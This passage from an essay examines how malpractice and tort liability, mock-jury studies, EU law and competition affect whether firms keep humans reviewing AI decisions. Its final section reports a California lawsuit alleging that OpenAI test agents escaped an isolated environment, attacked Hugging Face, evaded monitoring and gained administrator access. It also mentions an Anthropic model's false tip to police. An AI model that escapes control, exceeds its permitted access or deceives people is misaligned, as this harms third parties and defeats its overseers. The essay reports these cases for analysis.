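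But that comparison probably understates the pressure on her to agree when the software flags a scan. If she wrongly follows a flag, the result is a false alarm, which none of the five versions included. A needless follow-up scan will usually do less harm than an untreated bleed, so agreeing with the flag is safer for her. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and everyone pays more for health care.

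In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of the 65 radiologists surveyed said they were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In March 2026 the same research group published a follow-up study of 282 people, again using a case of a missed bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and found nothing. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

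When the radiologist did one reading, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When she did two, 52.9% did, close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. In *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Carey interprets the higher figure as a penalty for seeming to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but that can't be quite right because the radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions. Participants may have given her credit for more effort, but the researchers didn't investigate their reasons.

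The radiologist who read first in the experiment also read twice, so it is unclear whether participants valued her independent opinion or the extra look. The experiment also did not test whether reading twice helps when the AI misses the bleed too.

The extra reading didn't help the patient in the story, but it could save a clinic money. Suppose one scan in 20,000 ends in this kind of accident, a successful claim costs $1 million, and the participants' percentages are the clinic's chances of losing. Reading first then reduces expected liability by about $10.90 a scan. If the extra reading costs $10, the clinic saves about 90 cents a scan without preventing any injuries. A quick glance costing $2 would save it more, unless the patient's lawyer could show the jury how little time the doctor spent on it.

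A genuine first reading may also improve care, because people seem better at resisting bad advice once they have formed their own view. Bernstein told AJMC, in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that each practice has to weigh the longer reading time against the lower liability.

The radiology company Virtual Radiologic keeps the AI's result from its radiologists until they have signed their reports. If the AI disagrees, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. This process preserves an independent reading and adds a check, without asking the first radiologist to read every scan twice. It could also leave a damaging record if the first radiologist sticks to a wrong answer after both the AI and a colleague have questioned it. Neither mock-jury experiment tested that situation.

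### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses AI to recommend drug doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times as much. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the resulting treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

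Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans, Germans and German doctors in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Higher ratings mean a more reasonable decision and so a lower risk of liability.

| Doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
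| Accepts advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Americans in 2020 thought it slightly more reasonable for a doctor to accept unusual AI advice than to reject it, and the later groups saw no meaningful difference. These ratings don't support some legal scholars' warning that doctors who followed such advice would face liability for departing from standard care. In every group, the doctor who rejected standard advice, going against both the AI and ordinary practice, got the lowest rating.

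The American penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 between the two studies. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held, but the size of the penalty would also matter to a firm deciding how much to worry about overrides. The studies recruited through different survey companies, so the fall may not mean that the public has become more tolerant.

These results seem to conflict with the radiology experiments on whether following wrong AI advice helps a doctor. Tobia and colleagues' participants gave their two highest ratings to doctors who accepted advice that turned out to be wrong, whereas Bernstein's radiologist got no clear benefit from agreeing with wrong AI. But Tobia and colleagues had no version without AI, so their result could mean either that people reward doctors for following AI or that they punish doctors for overriding it. Bernstein's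 experiments included a version without AI, and their results suggest that people punish doctors for overriding AI.

The kind of error matters too. A doctor who gives the standard dose can defend it as ordinary practice even if the patient does badly, but a radiologist who misses a visible bleed has no similar defence. The questions also differed, and a rating of 4.55 out of 7 doesn't show whether a participant would have found the doctor liable.

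This suggests doctors have the most freedom to use their own judgment when the AI recommends something unusual. When the AI recommends standard care, a doctor who overrides it should record a good reason. None of these medical experiments included a hospital that let the AI decide alone.

### Drivers, passengers and carmakers

Experiments on cars do include a machine working alone. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) gave participants scenarios in which a car hit and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, one driver made the fatal mistake and a backup driver failed to correct it. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility out of 100.

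In an experiment with 382 people, the machine and its maker received a blame score of 75.6 when the car was fully automated and 59.5 when a human was supposed to supervise, although the machine made the same mistake in both cases. In another experiment, the machine driving the car scored 68 when its backup was also a machine and 57.2 when its backup was a human. A carmaker is therefore blamed less with a human supervisor than with a second computer, even if the computer would be the better backup.

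That reduction depends on the human also making a mistake. When only one driver erred, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first two experiments but only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The Miami jury also blamed the human more, putting two thirds of the fault on Tesla's customer, but it imposed punitive damages on Tesla as well.

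Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in every situation they tested. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that whether people blame the human or the machine more depends on the comparison. Awad and Levine's result concerns a human and a machine that both fail in the same car, so it is weak evidence of how people would compare a human driver's crash with a driverless car's.

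People can blame a human who had no real control, an idea close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more if the machine has a manual mode, even when the human had no time or ability to use it. This finding gives a carmaker a reason to include a manual mode that adds nothing to safety. People may still blame the occupants if the controls are removed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible because the occupants should have foreseen the danger.

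### Blame that the AI can't bear

Office workers may face the same problem. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants were told about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member was at fault. They assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people's belief that AI has less autonomy. The shift would help a bank little in court, because the bank is vicariously liable for its employee.

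Nguyen and colleagues came closer to a real jury's task by asking 199 people to divide fault by percentage. The cases included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a company's data. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks, 69 gave the AI itself some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

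When participants divided the blame again without the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or victim instead of the company in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Often the participant had raised all the other shares in proportion, but in 26 answers the user or victim gained more than a proportional increase would give them. In an extreme case, one participant had first given the AI 15%, the victim 10%, the user 35% and the company that deployed the AI 40%, then gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company 30%.

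California bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy but still lets them argue that other people were at fault, which could have a similar effect. A company whose customers supervise its AI could pay a smaller share of the damages. If its employees supervise the AI, the company must generally pay their share too.

People who supervise machines don't always feel the responsibility that others assign to them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched an automated delivery drone and chose what to do in ten emergencies. An AI limited their choice to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one action available felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

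The people with only one available action also made better decisions, because the AI had left them only the right option in the earlier emergencies. But a person who can only press "approve" adds no judgment of their own. If jurors react as Arnestad's participants did, they may still blame that person for failing to intervene. Liability is unlikely to make people more careful if they think their actions won't matter.

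### From survey answers to verdicts

Participants in these experiments read a short account alone. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Bernstein's mock jurors got fewer details than real jurors would. Real jurors also deliberate, and if juries usually reach the verdict that most members favoured at the start, a moderate difference in a survey could become a large one in verdicts. If the public is evenly split, most of a randomly drawn jury of twelve will start out favouring the patient about 39% of the time. If 72.9% of the public favour the patient, that rises to about 92%.

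Lawyers and judges could also reduce the differences. A judge decides what evidence the jury may hear, including the AI's error rate. Each side normally calls its own medical expert. An expert who explains why competent radiologists dismiss many of the AI's flags might remove much of the penalty for overriding it. In Germany, courts appoint independent experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The German doctors in Tacconelli and colleagues' study stood in for those experts and were more lenient than the public, but they worked at academic hospitals and may have had little courtroom experience.

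Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but jurors' views still matter because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, both sides bargain with the likely verdict in mind. A hospital's insurer could also use evidence about jurors' views to decide how the hospital's doctors should work with AI.

In all the malpractice experiments, the patient has already been harmed, so they don't measure how often each arrangement causes harm. A clinic needs to know that as well as how likely it is to be held liable afterward. The comparison below uses the invented accident rates and $20 review from the first section, and treats the follow-up experiment's percentages as the chance of paying $1 million.

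| Arrangement | Accident rate | Odds of paying | Expected liability per scan | Review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor checks after the AI | 1 in 20,000 | 74.7% | $37.35 | $20 | $57.35 |
| Doctor reads first, then checks | 1 in 20,000 | 52.9% | $26.45 | $30 | $56.45 |
| AI works alone | 1 in 16,000 | Unknown | Up to $62.50 | $0 | Up to $62.50 |

The clinic would keep a doctor only if it expected to lose more than about 90% of cases in which the AI had worked alone. Awad and Levine's 75.6 for a fully automated car can't be used as the missing figure in the table, because it is a blame rating, not a probability. If having the doctor read first also caught more bleeds, the clinic would have a stronger reason to keep the doctor and to pay for a careful first reading.

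## Whether liability is large enough to outweigh the savings from automation

A firm that pays for all the harm its software causes should spend $20 on reviewing a decision only if the review prevents more than $20 of expected harm. When an error costs $1 million, as a missed tumour does in the clinic example, review has to prevent more than 2 errors per 100,000 decisions. When an error costs $1,000, as a wrongly refused insurance claim might, it has to prevent more than 2 per 100 decisions.

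A reviewer can't prevent more errors than the machine makes. If each error costs $1,000 and the machine errs less than 2% of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error saves less than $20 per decision, and most reviewers miss some. The table below shows the error rate above which a $20 review saves more than it costs, assuming the reviewer catches half the errors and adds none.

| Harm from one error | If the firm pays for all the harm | If the firm pays for a tenth of it |
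|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| $100,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 4 in 1,000 |
| $1 million | 4 in 100,000 | 4 in 10,000 |

A firm that pays for all the harm its errors cause has a reason to keep reviewing scans long after it has stopped reviewing refunds, because each misread scan can do far more harm. Software that makes five $1,000 errors in 100 refund decisions causes an average of $50 of harm per decision, and so does software that makes five $1 million errors in 100,000 scans. Scan software that accurate would be excellent, yet it would cause as much harm per decision as refund software that few firms would buy.

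Liability also gives firms less reason to keep human reviewers as machines improve. Suppose a machine starts with 1 harmful error in 1,000 decisions and its error rate halves every year. Human review stops being worth its cost after two years if each error costs $100,000, and after five if each costs $1 million. Making errors ten times as costly therefore extends review by only about three years, and by less if the reviewer becomes less careful as the machine improves. Higher liability also keeps review worthwhile at lower error rates, where people are least suited to it because they struggle to stay alert for rare errors.

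A firm can, however, review only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose a machine gets 1 in 100 decisions wrong at $1,000 each, and half its errors fall among the 5% of decisions with the lowest confidence scores. One in ten of those decisions is then wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those errors saves $50 per decision reviewed, which is more than the $20 the review costs. Reviewing the other 95% would cost more than it saves. Liability could therefore keep a few reviewers in an otherwise automatic process, provided the confidence scores predict errors well.

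### Why firms pay for only part of the harm

These sums assume that the firm pays in full, but it often won't. The largest exception is purely financial harm. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that most tort liability applies to harm in the physical world, which has made software developers hard to sue. American courts generally don't let someone recover a purely financial loss from a stranger who was merely careless. They allow some exceptions, and a similar one in British Columbia covered Air Canada's chatbot. Cases of physical harm are only a small fraction of AI applications, according to Herbosch, so the limits on recovering financial losses may matter more than the general rule that firms pay for the harm they cause.

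Firms also pay little for small losses spread over many people, because few people hire a lawyer over $1,000. If one victim in twenty files a claim, a $1,000 error costs the firm $50 on average, so a $20 review of each decision would have to prevent 40 errors in every 100 decisions to pay for itself. Class actions can combine small claims, but many consumer contracts forbid them and require individual arbitration, and American courts usually enforce those terms.

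A patient who says that a clinic was careless to remove its doctor must normally prove that the removal caused the harm, by showing that a doctor would more likely than not have caught the error. If doctors catch 40% of the software's errors, no patient can show this from the statistics alone, and the clinic may owe nothing for any of those errors. In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. A firm therefore takes less legal risk by removing human review when that review is weak. Some American states relax this standard of proof by letting patients recover for a lost chance of a better outcome. A patient can also avoid having to prove what a doctor would have caught by arguing that the clinic should never have bought the software.

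Contracts reduce developers' liability further. Ball notes that developers offer software "as is" and disclaim all liability in terms that customers can't negotiate. Judges struck down similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century, but the ones for software have mostly survived.

A firm also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $50 million sells software with a 1% yearly chance of a hidden fault that would do $1 billion of harm. A precaution that removed the fault would save victims $10 million a year on average, but it would save the company only $500,000, because bankruptcy caps its loss. Insurance would normally cover the harm the company couldn't pay for, but the new exclusions for AI remove that coverage.

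These discounts multiply. Suppose half of a clinic's injured patients sue, 40% of those can prove their case, and the clinic can pay half of what it then owes. The clinic pays for a tenth of the harm. The doctor who prevented 5 errors in 100,000 scans spares patients $50 of expected harm per scan, but she saves the clinic only $5 and costs it $20, so the clinic removes her. Legal fees and bad publicity would raise the $5 somewhat, but probably not to $20.

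Larger awards could make up for the harms a firm never pays for. If a firm pays for one harm in ten, courts would have to charge it ten times the damage to restore its incentive to prevent harm. Punitive damages sometimes have that effect, as they did for Tesla in Miami, but juries award them for bad conduct and don't set them by how likely the firm was to be caught.

A customer can try to get the same result by contract. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a provider that sells AI-produced expert work and promises capable human backup. The customer can't see whether the people providing that backup could catch an error, so the provider agrees to pay if the work fails. If the customer can prove only half of the failures, the payment must be at least twice the loss to cover the customer's losses on average. The provider must also be able to pay that much, and a court must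 be willing to enforce the clause. American courts generally limit agreed damages to compensation. English courts have allowed more since 2015 if the clause protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it, but Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has accepted human backup as such an interest.

### Dean Ball's case against relying on lawsuits

Ball also has broader objections to liability. He compares suing to a casino in which only the luckiest win large sums, and he thinks courts tend to stretch liability rules until they cover far more than anyone intended. He says many technologies, including COVID vaccines and rocket launches, flourished partly because the law limited their liability. He doesn't expect AI developers to keep the protection that software has had, and he isn't sure they should.

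He would like AI companies and their business customers to allocate most risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. An AI company might promise a florist generous cover and offer a hospital much less. In exchange, the company would be protected from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish enough about their models for customers to judge the risk.

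The effect on human review would depend on the terms of the indemnity. A blanket indemnity would leave the hospital no reason to pay for a doctor to check the AI's output. But an AI company that has to pay for errors might offer better terms to hospitals whose doctors actually check, and it could require records as proof.

In a reply published beneath the essay, a reader makes the most important objection, that contracts can't settle what a developer owes an injured bystander who never signed one. Ball's contracts could include payments to bystanders, but bystanders don't take part in negotiating them. The amount the two companies agree to pay will depend on what a court would otherwise have made them pay.

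Ball concedes that contracts wouldn't handle catastrophes, such as a pandemic that starts with an AI-assisted experiment. He thinks liability does little there either, because managers tend to ignore such enormous losses instead of spending money to prevent them. They also have a financial reason to ignore them, since bankruptcy limits how much the firm would pay. Other errors are too small for anyone to sue over. This suggests that liability best protects human review when a harm is large enough to justify a lawsuit but small enough for the firm to pay.

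### What European law covers

The EU has closed some of these gaps for physical harm by extending strict product liability to software. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service from that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

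The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. A patient whose tumour the software missed can claim. People who were wrongly refused a loan or a job by software have to rely on other national law, because their loss is purely financial. So do companies, because only natural persons can claim under the directive.

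The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove the defect and the causal link. Once a claim looks plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption, but it can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. If the manufacturer is insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through a separate scheme.

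Under one article, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm, which makes a human reviewer much less useful as someone to blame. If defective software misses a tumour and an inattentive doctor signs the reading, the patient can still recover full damages from the manufacturer, which may then pursue the doctor under national law. But liability can shrink if the injured person was at fault, so a manufacturer still gains from having the customer supervise the machine, as carmakers do with Level 2 driving.

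The directive affects the hospital much less. A hospital that buys scan-reading software and dismisses its radiologists is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the software or develops its own. Its liability for removing them depends on national negligence law, which gives the claimant none of the directive's new presumptions. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased claims based on fault, partly by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases where a high-risk system's design did not allow effective human oversight. The European Commission dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and, according to Bauer, has nothing planned in its place.

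The EU also requires human oversight directly. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Unlike the incentive from liability, this duty remains when the system improves or when a reviewer costs the firm more than she saves it.

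It hasn't started yet, however. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives both dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

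When the duty applies, it could also increase liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A patient might argue that software fails to meet such a requirement if no doctor could effectively override it, though no court has had the chance to rule on this.

It is less certain whether the duty produces real review. Bauer points out that a regulator can see that a firm has assigned and trained someone, but can't easily see whether that person would catch an error. He cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. However, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system doesn't leave the high-risk category just because a firm adds a person who can't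 overturn its output.

### Whether competition pushes humans out

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms will face heavy competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI, because a company that insists on human oversight would fall behind rivals whose systems decide faster and more cheaply. The remedies they discuss include legal requirements for human oversight of critical decisions.

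The $20 doesn't include the cost of delay. If an agent can finish a job in a minute but waits two hours for someone to approve each step, the firm pays for the delay as well as the reviewer. It can reduce the delay by asking for fewer approvals or by tolerating quick ones, and people who face constant requests tend to stop reading them. Competition can therefore make review superficial even before firms stop employing reviewers.

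In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, law professor Frank Fagan (2026) argues that owners give managers discretion because nobody can foresee every circumstance. Where a decision is computable, a machine can apply the owner's rules continuously, and owners might hand even broad monitoring to machines. His example is an email newsletter that gathers articles, sends itself out and collects subscriptions. But he says no corporation has yet given up managers' discretion altogether, because circumstances still change in ways nobody understands in advance.

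Fagan worries that algorithms with untraceable owners would escape tax and could undercut businesses that pay it. They would also escape liability, because an injured person would have no one to sue. He proposes letting whoever takes control of such a system become its owner, with bounties if necessary. A court could then hold the new owner responsible for what the system did from then on.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors to be good business, so firms have their own reasons to keep it under control. The history of self-driving cars gives this argument some support. Uber and Cruise each lost far more from one badly handled crash than the victim could have won in damages, while Waymo, which has a much better safety record, is still expanding. But Waymo controls its cars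 through engineering and testing, with nobody at the wheel, so a firm can keep AI under control in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense without having a person approve each decision.

Herbosch is also optimistic, but more about the law than about firms. He argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law needs targeted changes rather than a new system. Causation in AI cases is difficult in much the way it already is in malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American makers are liable even if they were careful. He sees special difficulties with very complex systems and with systems that mostly benefit people other than the firm. His argument doesn't imply that firms will keep people in the loop, since tort law could govern agents well by making firms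 pay for the harm caused by agents that work alone.

The two sides differ partly over how much of the harm firms pay for. In the original clinic example, full liability made a scan cost $70 with the doctor and $100 without, so competition between such clinics would favour the one with the doctor. If every clinic pays for only a tenth of the harm, a scan costs $25 with the doctor and $10 without, and a clinic that has a doctor must either charge $15 more per scan or drop the doctor. Competition makes firms respond more strongly to liability, whether the level of liability favours keeping the doctor or dropping the doctor.

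Timing supports the view that firms will remove humans from the loop. The savings from removing a reviewer arrive every week, while the Miami verdict came more than six years after the crash. A start-up competing for customers may reasonably doubt that it will still exist when the lawsuits end. Once errors are so rare that a reviewer costs more than she saves, a firm has no reason under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to keep her unless the law requires it.

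### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over agents that had escaped human control. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

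The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws and missed signs that agents had already got out. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders. It had publicly reported 27 losses of control, according to Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*.

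California's complaint is that OpenAI failed to supervise hundreds of agents. Someone was supposed to be monitoring them, though nobody expected a person to approve every command they ran. OpenAI has admitted that it didn't monitor the agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

Hugging Face would have a poor claim under the EU's new directive because it is a company, it uses its data professionally, and OpenAI hadn't put the test agents on the market. Ball's contracts also wouldn't obviously help a website that an agent attacks without warning. The complaint similarly objects to the public having to pay for its own protection against AI companies' experiments.

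California makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is that OpenAI misled people about how closely it watched its tests, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is close to Learned Hand's weighing of risk against the burden of precautions. A court could find OpenAI's statements misleading without deciding how much supervision agents need, so a win on the first claim alone would give little guidance on whether weak safeguards are themselves a fault.

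The state also hasn't sued for negligence, so the case may never produce a ruling on the standard of care for AI agents. Florida did plead negligence and strict liability when it sued OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but that case is about ChatGPT's effects on its users.

The penalties in California's suit against OpenAI could be tiny. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than the yearly pay of an average American radiologist. Counting each misled customer separately would produce a far larger sum, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order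 changes to its practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An order to monitor agents properly would work like the AI Act's oversight duty, because OpenAI would have to obey it even if monitoring cost more than the company was likely to pay for harm.

In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that California's suit seems to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That would be a weak legal defence, because *The T.J. Hooper* held that a whole industry can be careless. It also helps four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI under the same competition law four days before California sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)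 lists incidents at more than one of these companies, including the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

OpenAI had promised to isolate its tests better and spend more on ways to intervene when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It began that work before the state sued. Fear of liability may have contributed, but so might embarrassment or the discovery that a swarm of agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

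No court had ruled on either of California's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case on 17 November, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no further step in court. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the nuisance claim before any trial. If the judge refuses, AI companies will have to plan for the possibility that a state can sue them over poorly supervised agents without finding a victim who can prove a loss.
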